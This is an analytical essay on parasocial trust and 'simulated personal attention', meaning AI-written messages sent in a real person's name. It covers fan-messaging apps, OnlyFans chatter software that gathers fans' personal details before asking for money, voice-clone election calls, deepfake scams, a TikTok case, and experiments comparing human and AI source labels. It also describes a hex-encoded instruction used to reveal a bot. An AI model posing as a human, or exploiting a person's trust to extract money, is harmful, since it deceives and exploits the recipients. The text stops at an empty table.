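# Simulated Personal Attention from AI and the Exploitation of Parasocial Trust

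## Parasocial relationships and why people trust someone they have never met

A parasocial relationship is a lasting, one-sided bond with a media figure who does not know you, such as a newsreader, singer, streamer, politician or television doctor. Public Health Post's *Familiar Faces, Risky Choices* reports that around 51% of Americans say they have had such a bond at some point. People who have one often trust the figure enough to believe what she tells them, take her advice, and sometimes write to her about things they have told nobody else. For most of the history of broadcasting, she could answer only a handful of them. AI systems can now answer all of them in her name, using some knowledge of each person, whether or not she reads their messages. These replies draw on an existing bond that formed through one-way media.

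### Intimacy at a distance

The social scientists Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl named the phenomenon in 1956, in an article for the journal *Psychiatry* called "Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction". They worked from observation of radio and television personalities, not experiments, according to AURA Lab's *parasocial interaction*, a university explainer. They were interested in a new kind of programme they called the personality show; most of these were talk shows. The historian Brendan Mackie, in *Why Can’t We Be Friends*, describes the devices Horton and Wohl identified: a camera close enough to catch every change in the host's face, a set that looked like a den or a bedroom, personal details let slip over the weeks, and a host who spoke straight to the viewer and anticipated the viewer's answers.

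That last device matters most. Suppose a host asks how your day was, waits a second, and says, "I know, mine too." The host can't hear the viewer, but viewers tend to answer, aloud or in their heads, and the host has guessed the most likely answer, so the reply fits. The better it fits, the more readily the viewer answers the next time. Horton and Wohl called this "simulacrum of conversational give and take" para-social interaction. *Parasoziale Interaktion* (Hippel, 2003) quotes the passage in a close reading of their theory.

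*The Differential Effects of Direct Address on Parasocial Experience and Identification* reports a later experiment that isolated the effect of speaking into the camera. People watched clips from the television drama *House of Cards*, whose main character often turns and talks to the audience, either with or without these asides. The researchers expected the asides to strengthen viewers' sense of interacting with the character but not to change identification, in which viewers merge their own identity with the character's. The results supported this distinction between feeling that one is with a character and imagining that one is the character.

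One difference between parasocial and ordinary relationships is that viewers owe the host very little and can walk out in the middle of a sentence. Horton and Wohl thought this was only a matter of degree, since people also walk away from acquaintances. On Hippel's reading, the decisive difference is the lack of real reciprocity. Viewers can choose among the relationships on offer, but they cannot start a new one or change the one they have. The host has no information about how any viewer is responding and has to guess.

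Horton and Wohl's oddest case was *The Lonesome Gal*, a radio programme that began in Dayton, Ohio, in 1947 and was used to sell beer and tobacco. Its only character was a woman who spoke to the listener as the man she loved. The University of Missouri–Kansas City holds two recordings in its sound archive and has published a short account of the show. The performer, Jean King, called her listener baby, angel, dreamboat and muffin, and often opened by telling him that she loved him "better than anybody in the whole world". In the monologue that Horton and Wohl reproduced, she describes herself as one of millions of lonely girls, luckier than the lovers in Central Park because she has him, and asks, "Do you know that I am always thinking about you?" King kept her identity secret until 1953 and wore a mask for public appearances.

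More than 50 other stations eventually took the show, and King adapted her scripts to each market. This personalisation was crude, with one version per town, but it relied on a principle that still applies. A detail that fits the listener makes the words sound as if they were meant for him. Still, every listener could tell that this was a radio broadcast. A man in Dayton might enjoy the feeling that King was talking to him, but he could hardly suppose that she had thought about him in particular that evening.

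Listeners to such programmes tried to make contact with the hosts. Ted Malone's poetry programme *Between the Bookends* drew between 4,000 and 20,000 letters a month in 1935, its first year on national radio. One woman telegraphed Malone every day for six months in the hope of meeting him.

### An interaction and a relationship

Researchers who followed Horton and Wohl used "parasocial interaction" and "parasocial relationship" interchangeably for decades, but the field now separates them. A parasocial interaction is the feeling, while watching, listening or reading, that a media figure is responding to you. A parasocial relationship is a lasting bond with that figure. AURA Lab gives the example of someone who has watched the same nightly news anchor for years. When she answers his "good evening" aloud, she is having a parasocial interaction, which ends with the programme. She also misses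 him when he goes on holiday and trusts his account of events more than a stranger's. These are signs of a parasocial relationship, which continues when the television is off.

Repeated interactions can build a relationship, but either can occur without the other. A reader may grow deeply attached to a novelist who never addresses her, while a stranger in an advertisement can create a brief sense of interaction that leads to no lasting attachment. Riva Tukachinsky and two colleagues pooled the research in 2020 and found only a moderate correlation between measures of interaction and measures of relationship.

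A message that seems to answer you produces something like an interaction. Whether you believe it or act on it depends a good deal on the relationship you already felt you had with the apparent sender.

### Measuring a one-sided bond

Researchers mostly measure these bonds with questionnaires in which people rate how far they agree with statements about a media figure. The two most popular questionnaires date from the television era. The Parasocial Interaction Scale was written with newscasters in mind and has 20 statements, or 10 in a shorter version. The Audience-Persona Interaction Scale has 22 statements and was written for characters in situation comedies.

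Neither is entirely satisfactory, because both predate the split between interaction and relationship, and some scholars argue that the Parasocial Interaction Scale measures relationships. Hippel objected more fundamentally to the statements researchers were using by the mid-1980s. One was "I would like to meet my favorite newscaster in person". Hippel points out that agreeing with it shows a wish for ordinary social contact, which parasocial interaction is supposed to differ from. Another was that newscasters' jokes with one another make the news easier to watch. It is hard to see how agreeing with that shows any bond with the viewer.

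The newer Parasocial Relationships in Social Media survey (PRISM) adapts the older statements to online celebrities. Boyd, Rocconi and Morrow (2024), in *Construct validation and measurement invariance of the Parasocial Relationships in Social Media*, tested it on 606 adults, mostly young, recruited online in 2021. Each person named a favourite online celebrity, and the survey software inserted that name into all 22 statements. The statements fall into four groups. The last column below gives the correlation between each group's score and how often the person viewed or engaged with the celebrity's content (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one).

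| Dimension | Statements | Example (X is the celebrity) | Correlation with frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest In | 7 | "I care about what happens to X" | 0.30 |
| Knowledge Of | 5 | "Learning about X is important to me" | 0.25 |
| Identification With | 6 | "I usually agree with X" | 0.09 |
| Interaction With | 4 | "X makes me feel as if I am with a friend" | 0.27 |

The year people started following the celebrity made no detectable difference to any of the four. So someone who found a streamer last spring and watches daily tends to score higher than someone who has watched once a month since 2012.

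Public Health Post takes this to mean that trust and closeness can form quickly through repeated exposure. The survey is weak evidence for that claim, though it may well be true. Boyd and colleagues questioned each person only once, so the survey can't show whether people grew fond of a creator by watching or watched because they were already fond of them. Even the largest correlation explains only about a tenth of the variation. The 22 statements cover liking, curiosity, agreement and company but don't mention trust, so linking the results to trust needs a separate argument.

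A person could score the maximum on all 22 statements while fully aware that X, the celebrity, has never heard of her. The statement that comes closest to describing personal attention is that X "understands the kinds of content I want to see".

### Who forms these bonds

People often picture those who form parasocial relationships as isolated, short of friends and making do with a voice on the radio. *The Lonesome Gal* encourages this picture, and on some readings Horton and Wohl did too. Mackie reads them as arguing that the shows gave lonely and marginal people a belonging they could not get elsewhere. Hippel reads them as saying that, for most people, the bond is a normal supplement to ordinary relationships. On Hippel's reading, they treated the viewer who replaces ordinary relationships with the bond as an extreme case, which later writers mistook for the typical one.

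The evidence favours the view that parasocial relationships extend people's social lives rather than replace them. *Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships* (Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier, 2020) reached this conclusion after combining 120 studies from four decades. It found no significant relationship between the strength of parasocial relationships and social deficiencies, such as a lack of companionship. Strong bonds were associated with things that help people make friends, such as homophily, the sense that the other person is like oneself. They were also associated with absorption in stories and with being persuaded.

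An average over 120 studies could still include some lonely people for whom a particular bond matters enormously. But it does show that the problem isn't limited to a few odd fans. Most people who feel they know a podcaster came to feel that way in the same way they got to know their colleagues.

### Why the bond produces trust

People trust someone they have never met partly because that person has become familiar. After hearing the same voice every morning for three years and coming to no harm from it, a listener stops thinking of it as a stranger's. Public Health Post notes that people may accept a claim with less scrutiny when it comes from someone familiar or emotionally important. This is usually sensible, since nobody can check everything and the people around us have mostly earned some trust.

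Self-disclosure adds to parasocial trust. Mary Margaret McBride, who hosted shows on American network radio from 1934 to 1954, chatted without a script about her guests' private lives as well as their work. *Aural Intimacies* (Couture, 2019) describes her listeners' feelings of closeness, trust and loyalty towards her. Mackie gives a more recent example as a fan of the McElroy brothers' comedy podcasts. Mackie knows the brothers' childhood nicknames, their struggles with depression and social anxiety, and that one of them lost a job at a video shop for stealing a DVD.

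When a friend discloses something like that, you learn something about her. Her decision to tell you also shows that she has singled you out and is willing to give you some hold over her. A podcaster who makes the same disclosure hasn't chosen any particular listener, and has usually decided beforehand which embarrassments are safe to share. Yet a listener alone with earphones hears much the same words and tone that a friend would use.

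Familiarity and disclosure also give listeners a sense of knowing a podcaster's character. This sense is partly justified, because hundreds of hours of talk are real evidence about a person. A regular listener may predict better than the podcaster's neighbours how he will take a joke or treat a nervous guest. But the evidence is selective, and it concerns how he behaves towards guests, co-hosts and an audience. He has never dealt with the listener personally, so the listener has no direct evidence of how he would do so.

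Parasocial trust is a readiness to believe, confide in or act for a media figure because of a parasocial bond. This may be real trust or only a habit of relying on someone. The philosopher Annette Baier's "Trust and Antitrust" (1986) distinguishes the two. People can rely on many things without trust, including each other's routines and fears. Shoppers who have stopped trusting strangers, for example, may still rely on the strangers' fear of the security guard. In another of Baier's examples, Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had made no commitment to them.

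Baier describes trust as reliance on another person's good will towards you. You leave something you care about within that person's reach, often letting them decide how to look after it, and you accept that they could do harm but don't expect that they will. This reliance on good will is why a friend who repeats your secret has betrayed you, and not merely malfunctioned like a thermometer that misreads.

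By that test, fans do trust performers they have never met. Mackie reports that when one of the McElroys took over a show and its quality declined, listeners soon moved from criticizing the show to criticizing him. They were angry that he had pretended to be close to them and had failed to listen when it mattered, which are not complaints people make about a product that has got worse.

It seems possible to trust someone's good will even if she does not know you exist. A television doctor can care whether all her viewers stay well, and a viewer who counts on her not to recommend something dangerous for money is relying on good will in Baier's sense. Her good will is towards the audience, which includes him. It does not support more particular beliefs, such as that she remembers him, would want to hear about his divorce, or is worried about him tonight. For those he would need some sign that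 she had him in mind, which broadcasting could not supply.

### When the performer can write back

Through social media, public figures can give individual fans personal attention. A streamer on Twitch, a live video site, reads viewers' comments as they appear and answers some by name. Many streamers thank a viewer on air in return for a donation. On Patreon, where fans pay creators a monthly sum, the singer Amanda Palmer has offered webchats to supporters at one level and added personal postcards from her travels for those who pay more. Taylor Swift has turned up unannounced at fans' weddings. Mackie, who collects these cases, thinks they affect many more people than the few who receive the attention, because everyone else has seen that it can happen.

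This complicates the old definition of a parasocial relationship, which Boyd and colleagues still describe as one that the performer cannot reciprocate. A newsreader in 1956 could not reciprocate because broadcasting equipment only worked in one direction. A creator with a phone can, given the time and inclination, though time is the harder limit. Giving a single minute to each of a million followers would take about eight years of full-time work. The relationship therefore remains one-sided for nearly all followers, but no individual follower can be sure that hers is. The man in Dayton knew that the Lonesome Gal had not written to him, whereas a fan who finds a message from a singer on her phone may reasonably wonder whether the singer wrote it to her.

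Researchers have followed audiences online. One earlier count found just over 260 publications on parasocial phenomena in about six decades. *Research trends on parasocial interactions and relationships with media characters* (Schramm, Liebers and colleagues, 2024) covers 281 studies from 2016 to 2020 alone.

Fan-messaging apps make money from uncertainty about whether a message is personal. Bubble, from the South Korean company DearU, sells monthly subscriptions to messages from individual K-pop singers and other performers. The singer types one message, and the app delivers it to every subscriber. On each phone it appears in what looks like a private chat, which shows only the singer's messages and that subscriber's replies. The singer can also type a placeholder that the app replaces with each subscriber's chosen nickname, so a single "good night" can address thousands of people by name.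 Their replies reach the singer too fast to read in full.

The singer asks subscribers whether they have eaten. Most answer that they have, so the next message, "good, me too", fits most of the answers. Horton and Wohl would have recognised the technique, though the app adds a box where viewers can type their half of the conversation, which they used to imagine. Subscribers generally understand how the app works, and the singer does write the messages, which go to all of them. When a creator hires chatters, workers paid to write to fans in the creator's name, or sets up an AI clone, a system that talks as a particular real person, fans may not understand how it works and the creator may not have written the messages.

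A clone of this kind usually runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, one small piece at a time. The operator gives the model a description of the person, a sample of her real messages, and notes from the fan's earlier chats, followed by the fan's latest message. The model then generates the reply that best fits all of this, so the reply has her greetings, spelling and sort of joke, and can include a question about how the fan's driving test went.

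## What simulated personal attention is, and what it is not

A fan who reads that question about her driving test will probably suppose that the singer remembered it, though the singer may never have heard of the test. Simulated personal attention is a message of this kind. It presents a particular person as having attended to the recipient, when a machine produced it and that person did not. Four conditions have to hold:

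1. The apparent sender is a real person whom the recipient trusts.
2. The message implies that this person attended to this recipient, for example by reading what he wrote.
3. A machine wrote the message, and the apparent sender did not give him that attention.
4. The recipient does not know this.

Every statement in such a message can be true, and any advice in it can be good. The falsehood is about how the message came about, and the definition leaves open whether it harms or wrongs the recipient.

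The apparent sender could be a singer, a political candidate, a family doctor or a friend. Fans are in one way easier to mislead than friends, because a fan usually has no other way to reach the performer and check who sent the message.

### Neighbouring practices

A fundraising letter may carry the printed signature of a film star whom many readers trust, even if she has never seen the letter. But nobody who opens a letter addressed to "Dear Friend" thinks she wrote it with them in mind. Adding the reader's name changes little, since most people know that software can fill it in. Suppose, though, that a reader once wrote to her about his hip operation, and the letter includes a question about his hip. He will infer that she read what he wrote, and he will stop reading it as a form letter. This inference depends on what readers know about how organisations produce their mail, so a detail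 that was good evidence of attention in 2015 may be poor evidence once everyone expects software to supply it.

A message can imply attention without words. For *Social Media Clones* (2025), Liu, Shirvani and colleagues interviewed 32 social media users about eight imaginary products built on AI clones. One product, "Clone Housekeeping", keeps its owner active online by liking and commenting on friends' posts. A friend who sees the like on a photograph of her baby assumes the owner saw the photograph.

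Human ghostwriting differs from simulated personal attention in that a person writes the replies. Politicians' staff have long answered constituents in the politician's name, and chatters do the same for creators. The recipient is wrong about who read and answered his message, but a person did read it. When a subscriber writes about his divorce, the chatter who answers learns of it. If a model answers instead and nobody reviews the conversation, no person ever learns what he wrote.

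AI-drafted messages are harder to classify. Scientific American describes "chatfishing", in which people on dating apps get a chatbot to help them talk to a match. Apps such as Rizz and YourMove AI suggest replies to a screenshot of the conversation, and YourMove AI's marketing claims it "puts your texting on cruise control". A woman who reads her match's message, picks one of three suggested replies and rewrites the ending has given him her attention. She may seem wittier than she is, but that is a different pretence from simulating attention.

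Whether an AI-written reply simulates personal attention depends partly on what the sender read. A councillor might read a resident's letter about a clinic that is closing, tell a model to write that she is sorry and will raise it on Tuesday, and then check the result. The resident has had her attention, and she has saved herself some typing. If she reads only the model's draft and not the letter, she could not tell anyone the next day what was closing. Approving the draft makes her responsible for it, but the resident has not had the attention that the reply implies.

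The recipient often can't tell these cases apart. Liu and colleagues note that in May 2023 LinkedIn gave recruiters a tool that writes personalised messages to job candidates. One recruiter may study a candidate's profile for ten minutes before using the tool and another may not open the profile at all, but both candidates could receive much the same compliment on their work.

Simulated personal attention requires that the recipient does not know the attention is simulated, so a disclosed AI clone does not qualify. Someone who opens an app labelled as the AI version of a singer, and understands the label, can enjoy the conversation without believing that the singer is taking part. Disclosure in terms of service that the recipient never opened does not count, because the condition depends on what he actually knows.

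With fictional companions and invented romantic partners, the apparent sender does not exist. Fortune (2025) reported on "Liz", an AI account that Meta ran on its social networks and that claimed to be a "Black queer momma". An older form of the practice uses human operators. For an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2023) and VICE World News, a 37-year-old man in London took work as a chat operator and exchanged messages with paying men as "Julie", an invented woman who was supposedly looking for a fling.

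People have no reason to trust an invented character at the start, so her operators have to build that trust one message at a time. A message in a known performer's name starts with whatever trust she has earned over years of real work. It also makes a claim about a living person's attention that is either true or false. These two features set the practice apart from the use of invented characters, even when the invented characters do more damage.

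### Why attention counts as evidence

People value a personal message partly for its own sake and partly for what they can infer from it. They may infer that any advice in it fits their case. When a doctor writes "I've looked at your results and there's nothing to worry about", the reassurance is worth very little if the doctor hasn't looked at the results. They may also infer that the sender cares, which is the more important inference for fans.

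That inference works because attention takes time. A thoughtful note might take ten minutes, and few people spend ten minutes on somebody who means nothing to them. Economists call this a costly signal, which is reliable because faking it takes more effort than most fakers would put in. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers can infer ability from a degree even if students learn nothing useful, because able students find the degree easier to earn. Similarly, spending ten minutes on a friend's bad news is easier for someone who wanted to hear from the friend anyway.

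A worked example shows how strong the evidence can be. Imagine 1,000 people who might write to you, of whom 100, or 10%, care about you. Writing takes effort, so only half of those who care do it, along with 1% of those who don't. You can then expect 50 messages from people who care and 9 from people who don't. The chance that any given message comes from someone who cares is

(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.050 / 0.059 ≈ 85%.

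One message has raised the chance from 10% to about 85%. Silence is evidence too, though weaker: it lowers the chance to about 5%.

If everybody now has a tool that writes an equally thoughtful message in a second, the 900 who don't care may also start sending messages at the 50% rate. They would then send 450, while those who care would still send 50. The chance that a message comes from someone who cares would be 50 in 500, or 10%, the same as before you opened it. Someone who sends nothing would also have a 10% chance of caring. The messages would no longer indicate who cares, although each would read as well as before.

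An unsuspecting recipient still believes there is an 85% chance that the sender cares. If all 500 recipients of such messages believe this, together they will expect about 420 caring senders, but there are only 50. The recipients aren't reasoning badly, because they are applying a rule that worked well for as long as writing took effort.

Even slight suspicion makes a large difference. Suppose the recipient knows the tool exists and has to guess how many uncaring senders use it. Those who use it send at the 50% rate, and the rest at 1%.

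| Share of uncaring senders with the tool | Their average sending rate | Chance that a message comes from someone who cares |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 85% |
| One in ten | 5.9% | 48% |
| Half | 25.5% | 18% |
| All | 50% | 10% |

If a recipient thinks just one in ten uncaring senders has the tool, a message that would once have nearly convinced him that the sender cares leaves him only about 50% sure. An operator who wants the message to be as convincing as before therefore has a strong reason to keep him from thinking about the tool at all.

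In this calculation, sincere senders also lose, because a well-informed recipient now gives no weight to messages from the 50 people who do care, even though they have written exactly what they would have written before. Some of the people Liu and colleagues interviewed anticipated this, expecting clones to make everyone online more sceptical. Most of the products discussed in those interviews did not exist yet, so the interviews are evidence of what users fear, not of what has happened.

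The percentages are invented, and the example treats care as all or nothing when it comes in degrees. More seriously, the example leaves out money. Fans on a subscription site pay, which gives a creator a reason to reply whether or not she cares about them. If payment alone led uncaring creators to reply 40% of the time, the chance that a creator who replied cared would be only 12%, even without AI. A clear-headed subscriber should never have taken a paid reply as strong evidence of affection.

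A paying fan might still want a creator's attention for its own sake. Someone who pays for an hour with a famous violinist wants the violinist in the room, and would feel cheated by a stand-in even if he never believed she was fond of him. So AI replies can deprive a fan of something he bought without changing what he ought to believe about the creator's feelings.

### The arithmetic of scale

Even a performer who cares about her fans does not have time to reply to each of them. Spending five minutes on each of 100,000 fans would take about 8,300 hours, or more than four years of full-time work, for a single round of replies. Many fans would hear back long after the event they wrote about.

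OnlyFans, a subscription site known mainly for pornography, sells the chance of contact with creators. It has a reported 190 million users and an estimated 2.1 million creators, according to *Your Online Girlfriend Is a Workforce*, a 2024 article in *Wired*. Even a modestly popular creator, according to the article, cannot keep up with the messages that arrive each day. The average is only about 90 users per creator, which would allow five minutes for each user in a working day, but users are concentrated on the popular accounts.

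Fans can do the same calculation, and it used to protect them. The two subscribers who sued OnlyFans over chatters started from the number of other subscribers a creator has to message, though VICE points out that they went to court with suspicion and no hard evidence. But a fan who does the calculation can still hope that the creator answered him herself, and a reply that mentions his own life encourages that hope.

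Paid writers can raise the limit, but hiring them makes sense only for fans who will spend enough to cover their wages. A ghostwritten message is therefore still a costly signal of a sort, because it shows that somebody expects the recipient to pay. With AI, one more reply costs almost nothing, so it becomes worth writing at length to people who may never spend anything.

### Two kinds of consent

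When an AI system speaks as a real person, both the person it imitates and the person it addresses might object. Current practice looks quite different depending on which of them has agreed.

| | The recipient has agreed to talk to an AI | The recipient has not agreed |
|---|---|---|
| **The person imitated has agreed** | Disclosed clones of creators and experts | AI tools that write for creators on subscription sites; candidates' voice-clone calls |
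| **The person imitated has not agreed** | Role-play of a real person at the user's request | Impostors |

Simulated personal attention belongs in the right-hand column, because someone who has knowingly agreed to talk to an AI is not mistaken about who is writing. The lower left corner is outside the definition for the same reason, though the person imitated may have many grounds for complaint. Cole (2026) reported in *'No One Is Like This'*, for example, that Meta's chatbot Muse has sexted with users while playing real people.

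### Clones that both sides have agreed to

Companies were mostly open about the fact that the early clones were AI. In May 2023 the influencer Caryn Marjorie launched CarynAI, a paid AI version of herself. That September Meta launched AI characters with celebrity personas, including Tom Brady's and Snoop Dogg's, which it later discontinued in favour of tools for building one's own chatbot. On OhChat, creators license their likeness for an AI version that fans can talk to at any hour. Finch, in *OnlyFans Twins*, names the former *Baywatch* actor Carmen Electra among those who have licensed theirs. Delphi sells clones to authors, coaches and other experts, whose followers can question a model built from the expert's books and talks.

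A person who consents to being cloned does not thereby consent to everything the clone generates. The Conversation reported in June 2024 that CarynAI offered fans sexual experiences without Marjorie's knowledge. The article describes the clone as "almost wholly subservient to its users", which Marjorie was not. She had agreed to let it use her name and manner before anyone could know what individual fans would ask of it. The fans had agreed to talk to an AI, and presumably many thought she approved of how it behaved.

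A clone can also move from one column of the table to the other without any change to the model. If its owner removes the label and connects it to her ordinary inbox, people will receive the same messages but think she is writing them.

### Chatters and the software that is replacing them

The chatter trade is the best-documented practice in which the person imitated has agreed to the imitation but the people receiving the messages have not. Agencies take over a creator's account and supply chatters, who write to fans as the creator. VICE quotes an agency's advertisement inviting creators to send in their content and "go enjoy your life with the money we make you". Not every creator uses an agency, but 404 Media describes dozens that advertise chatting services.

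Some agencies train their workers to cultivate trust. Peachey (2024), in *Sex workers, ‘chatters’ and the dark art of deception on OnlyFans*, obtained a 77-page manual from one agency. It told chatters to make the fan feel that he could "trust you more than anyone else in the world", and to keep alive his hope of a real girlfriend. The manual shows that at least one employer treated a fan's trust as something its workers should produce, but one manual can't show how the whole trade behaves.

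The definition excludes messages from chatters, because they are human, but includes the software that does their job. In *AI bots talk dirty so OnlyFans stars don't have to*, a Reuters investigation from July 2024, Marshall, Szep and So found companies openly advertising such software to agencies while subscribers were left to assume that they were chatting with the performer. The investigation covers two products that work differently.

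FlirtFlow, from the American company NEO Agency, can compose and send messages with no human help, according to the agency's chief executive, Luc Jaris. It starts with small talk, in what Jaris called a "conversational mode", to find out details such as where the subscriber lives and why he hates his boss. "What's his dog's name?" Jaris said. "You collect information." The requests for money come later. FlirtFlow gathers these details so that its messages suggest somebody listened. A message that mentioned the dog used to be decent evidence of that, much as a long message was evidence that somebody had spent time on it.

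Jaris said that the software worked best on accounts so busy that even 14 chatters might be too few. It was more likely to arouse suspicion among a small group of fans who were used to very personal replies. Human chatters also still did better with some erotic specialities. Language models have improved a lot since mid-2024, so these weaknesses are a poor guide to what similar products can do now.

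Botly, an Australian company, charged $15 a month for a program that reads a subscriber's question and the chat history and puts a suggested reply into the message box. The creator or a chatter can then edit the reply or send it as it is. If the creator herself reads the message and the draft, the subscriber has had her attention. If a chatter sends the reply, the human involved is not the person whose name is on it. Most of Botly's clients were management agencies, which suggests that chatters often sent the replies. Botly's founder, Kyle Hartley, spoke of subscribers who "seek companionship through these creators, even though it is an AI talking for them".

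OnlyFans' terms at the time stated, "You cannot use an AI chatbot to write chats or direct messages." Hartley argued that Botly got around the ban because a person still had to send each message. As worded, the rule concerns who writes the message rather than who sends it, so the argument looks weak. OnlyFans declined to answer Reuters' questions about AI on the site.

These accounts show that the products existed and that their makers sold them for this purpose, but they are much weaker evidence of how widely creators used them. NEO Agency managed about 70 creators, perhaps half of whom used FlirtFlow, and Jaris put the number at other agencies in the dozens. That is a tiny fraction of 2.1 million. Botly claimed more than 100,000 chats a month. All these figures come from people selling software, and they are more than two years old.

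More recent evidence suggests that the practice has spread but does not measure how far. In *The Real-Life Replicant Hunter*, Ditto (2026) interviewed Tanner O'Donnell, who tests AI systems professionally and exposes flirting bots in his spare time. The article describes creators using bots to manage clients from the first message. O'Donnell's impression is that most clients don't seem to know, and that many who do don't appear to care. His account suggests that not every subscriber is deceived, although someone who looks for bots as a hobby does not meet a representative sample of clients.

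It is difficult to prove from outside that an account uses AI. *Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human* (Arntz, 2026) describes an attempt by the developer Álvaro Martínez Majado, who wrote to several accounts that promoted OnlyFans pages. They asked him much the same questions in much the same order, as either a simple script or a bored employee might. Majado then sent one of them an instruction in hexadecimal, which can encode text as digits and letters that hardly anyone can read by eye. The instruction was to reply with the word "Pineapple", and the account did.

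A person could have pasted the code into a converter, but a worker keeping up dozens of flirtations has little reason to bother. A language model can decode it directly and tends to follow instructions. Arntz rightly treats the result as suggestive but not conclusive. The result also doesn't show whether the account represented a real creator, who would then be the apparent sender, or an invented one.

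### Candidates on the telephone

During India's 2024 general election, candidates authorised a different version of the practice, in which companies cloned their voices and used the clones to phone voters, often greeting them by name. *Wired* reported in May 2024 that voters had received more than 50 million AI voice-clone calls in the two months before polling began in April. The figure came from one of the country's largest business-messaging operators, which had some interest in reporting a large number.

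The candidates had consented to the calls, but nobody had asked the voters. The calls simulated personal attention only for voters who believed the candidate had rung them, and it isn't known how many did. People who had received automated calls before may have taken these for recordings with their name inserted, much like a form letter. But in 2024 few people had heard a politician's own voice say their name in an automated call, so others may have thought the candidate was on the line.

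The calls needed much simpler technology than a FlirtFlow conversation, because they used the same script for everyone in a constituency and changed only the name. They still reached more people than a candidate could phone in several lifetimes.

### When neither side has agreed

Impostors use a real person's name and face without that person's knowledge. Malwarebytes' *Scammers target OnlyFans users with deepfakes* (2026) describes criminals who set up fake accounts on TikTok and similar sites with material taken from real creators. They use deepfakes, AI-made images or video of a real person, to draw in the creator's fans with the promise of a live chat. The fans pay in advance, and the account then stops replying. Romance scams exploit the same feelings, often with an invented suitor, but these criminals exploit a bond that the creator's work has already formed with fans.

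In an August 2026 case with no obvious culprit, a TikTok user named Jessica had a long private exchange with a fellow creator called Grey about the health risks of melatonin, a sleep aid. One reply from Grey's account included a promise to check with her doctor. The next day, Jessica found a message from Grey saying that an "AI messenger" had written the earlier replies. "This was not me messaging you," Grey wrote, and asked how to turn it off. Collins (2026), in *‘This was not me’*, describes the screenshots and adds that Jessica had already suspected something was off. A video about the incident had passed 860,000 views when Miraflor (2026) published *Is TikTok AI Impersonating People Without Consent?*.

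Collins attributes the replies to a little-known TikTok setting. The closest match in TikTok's documentation is Message Assistant, a chatbot that answers private messages on behalf of businesses. TikTok launched it in November 2025 as Lead Genie, promising "a natural, human-like conversation" (TikTok, 2025). TikTok has been testing it in countries including the United States, according to TikTok's *About Message Assistant*, last updated in May 2026.

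Message Assistant is far from a perfect match. TikTok offers it only to a limited number of verified business accounts, and TikTok's *How to activate Message Assistant* says the business has to switch it on. The tool answers from information the business has uploaded, which would not normally include the owner's plans to see her doctor. TikTok also says customers learn at the start that they are messaging a virtual assistant. If Message Assistant did write to Jessica, somebody must have activated it on Grey's account without Grey realising what it did, and either the notice did not appear or Jessica missed it.

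Other explanations are possible. TikTok has a separate feature for automatic messages, but general accounts can't use it, and its prewritten replies could hardly sustain a long discussion of melatonin. Outside companies sell AI that could. Chatfuel's *TikTok Automations* describes one such product, Fuely AI, which answers people who message a customer's account. Grey might have connected a service like this and forgotten about it. Screenshots also can't rule out a prank or a third person with access to the account. It is documented that Grey disowned the messages. An AI likely wrote them, but the claim that it was TikTok's own AI is only a suspicion.

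Message Assistant, whether or not it was involved here, can produce conversations that contain both the business owner's words and the chatbot's. The chatbot pauses when the owner types a reply by hand, and it can start again after three minutes without another message from her. A customer who has just had a real answer from her, perhaps one only she could have given, has good reason to think she wrote the next message too.

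Jessica trusted Grey as a friend, not as a distant celebrity. She learned the truth within a day because Grey opened her own inbox and found a conversation she did not recognise, but a creator whose agency runs her account may never check her inbox.

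## What believing in a human sender adds to the same words

The replies on Jessica's phone read the same after she learned that Grey had not written them, but she now knew that no person had promised to check with a doctor. Psychologists study this contrast by showing people a message, telling some that a person wrote it and others that AI did, and comparing their reactions.

### Keeping the words and changing the label

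An AI-written message usually differs from a human one in wording as well as source. It often names the feeling the recipient described, and it never sounds tired. So if someone prefers a friend's note to a chatbot's, the reason could be the friend or the phrasing. Experimenters separate the two with a source label, a true or false statement to participants about who wrote a message. They assign the labels at random and keep the messages the same, or at least have the same model write them all under the same instructions. Apart from chance, the groups then differ only in what they believe about the author, so a gap in their ratings measures the effect of that belief.

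In an early and much-cited experiment of this kind, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) had participants describe a difficult situation they had been through and gave them a reply from either a person or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reports that Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, provided that the participants thought a person had written them. When both kinds of reply were truthfully labelled, people felt equally heard by either, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025). The AI label roughly offset the advantage of the chatbot's better wording.

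*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* reports another experiment, which compared answers that ChatGPT and physicians had given to patients on an online forum, with the labels sometimes swapped. Readers gave ChatGPT's answers an average of 3.25 for empathy and the physicians' 2.60. They also gave higher ratings to answers they believed a physician had written. The label had about the same effect on both kinds of answer, so ChatGPT's answers got the highest ratings when they were labeled as a physician's.

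An operator who sends AI-written messages in a trusted person's name combines AI's wording with the recipient's belief in a human sender. In *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of recent research, Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) found the same two effects repeatedly: people rate AI's language as more empathic, and rate text as less empathic when they think AI wrote it. Any operator who uses AI can benefit from its wording, but one who conceals it also avoids the lower ratings that come with disclosure.

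### Fifteen minutes with a partner who wasn't there

In 2026, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues applied the method to a whole conversation in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. They recruited 492 students through German universities and had each spend about 15 minutes on a text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers answer the same series of questions, meant to get them to reveal more and more about themselves. Some participants got eight small-talk questions, and others got eight deep-talk questions on subjects such as their most treasured memory. After typing each answer, participants read their partner's.

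Participants had no live partner. The researchers had collected some answers in advance from students who visited their laboratory, and had generated others with PaLM 2, a Google model, by telling it in one sentence to invent six students and answer as them. A 50-second "waiting room" and random pauses between answers made the exchange seem live. Of the 359 people recruited for the conversations with a supposed human, the researchers excluded only six for doubting the cover story.

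Afterwards, participants showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, ranging from barely touching to almost merged. The average scores were as follows.

| Questions | Label | Answers written by people | Answers written by PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
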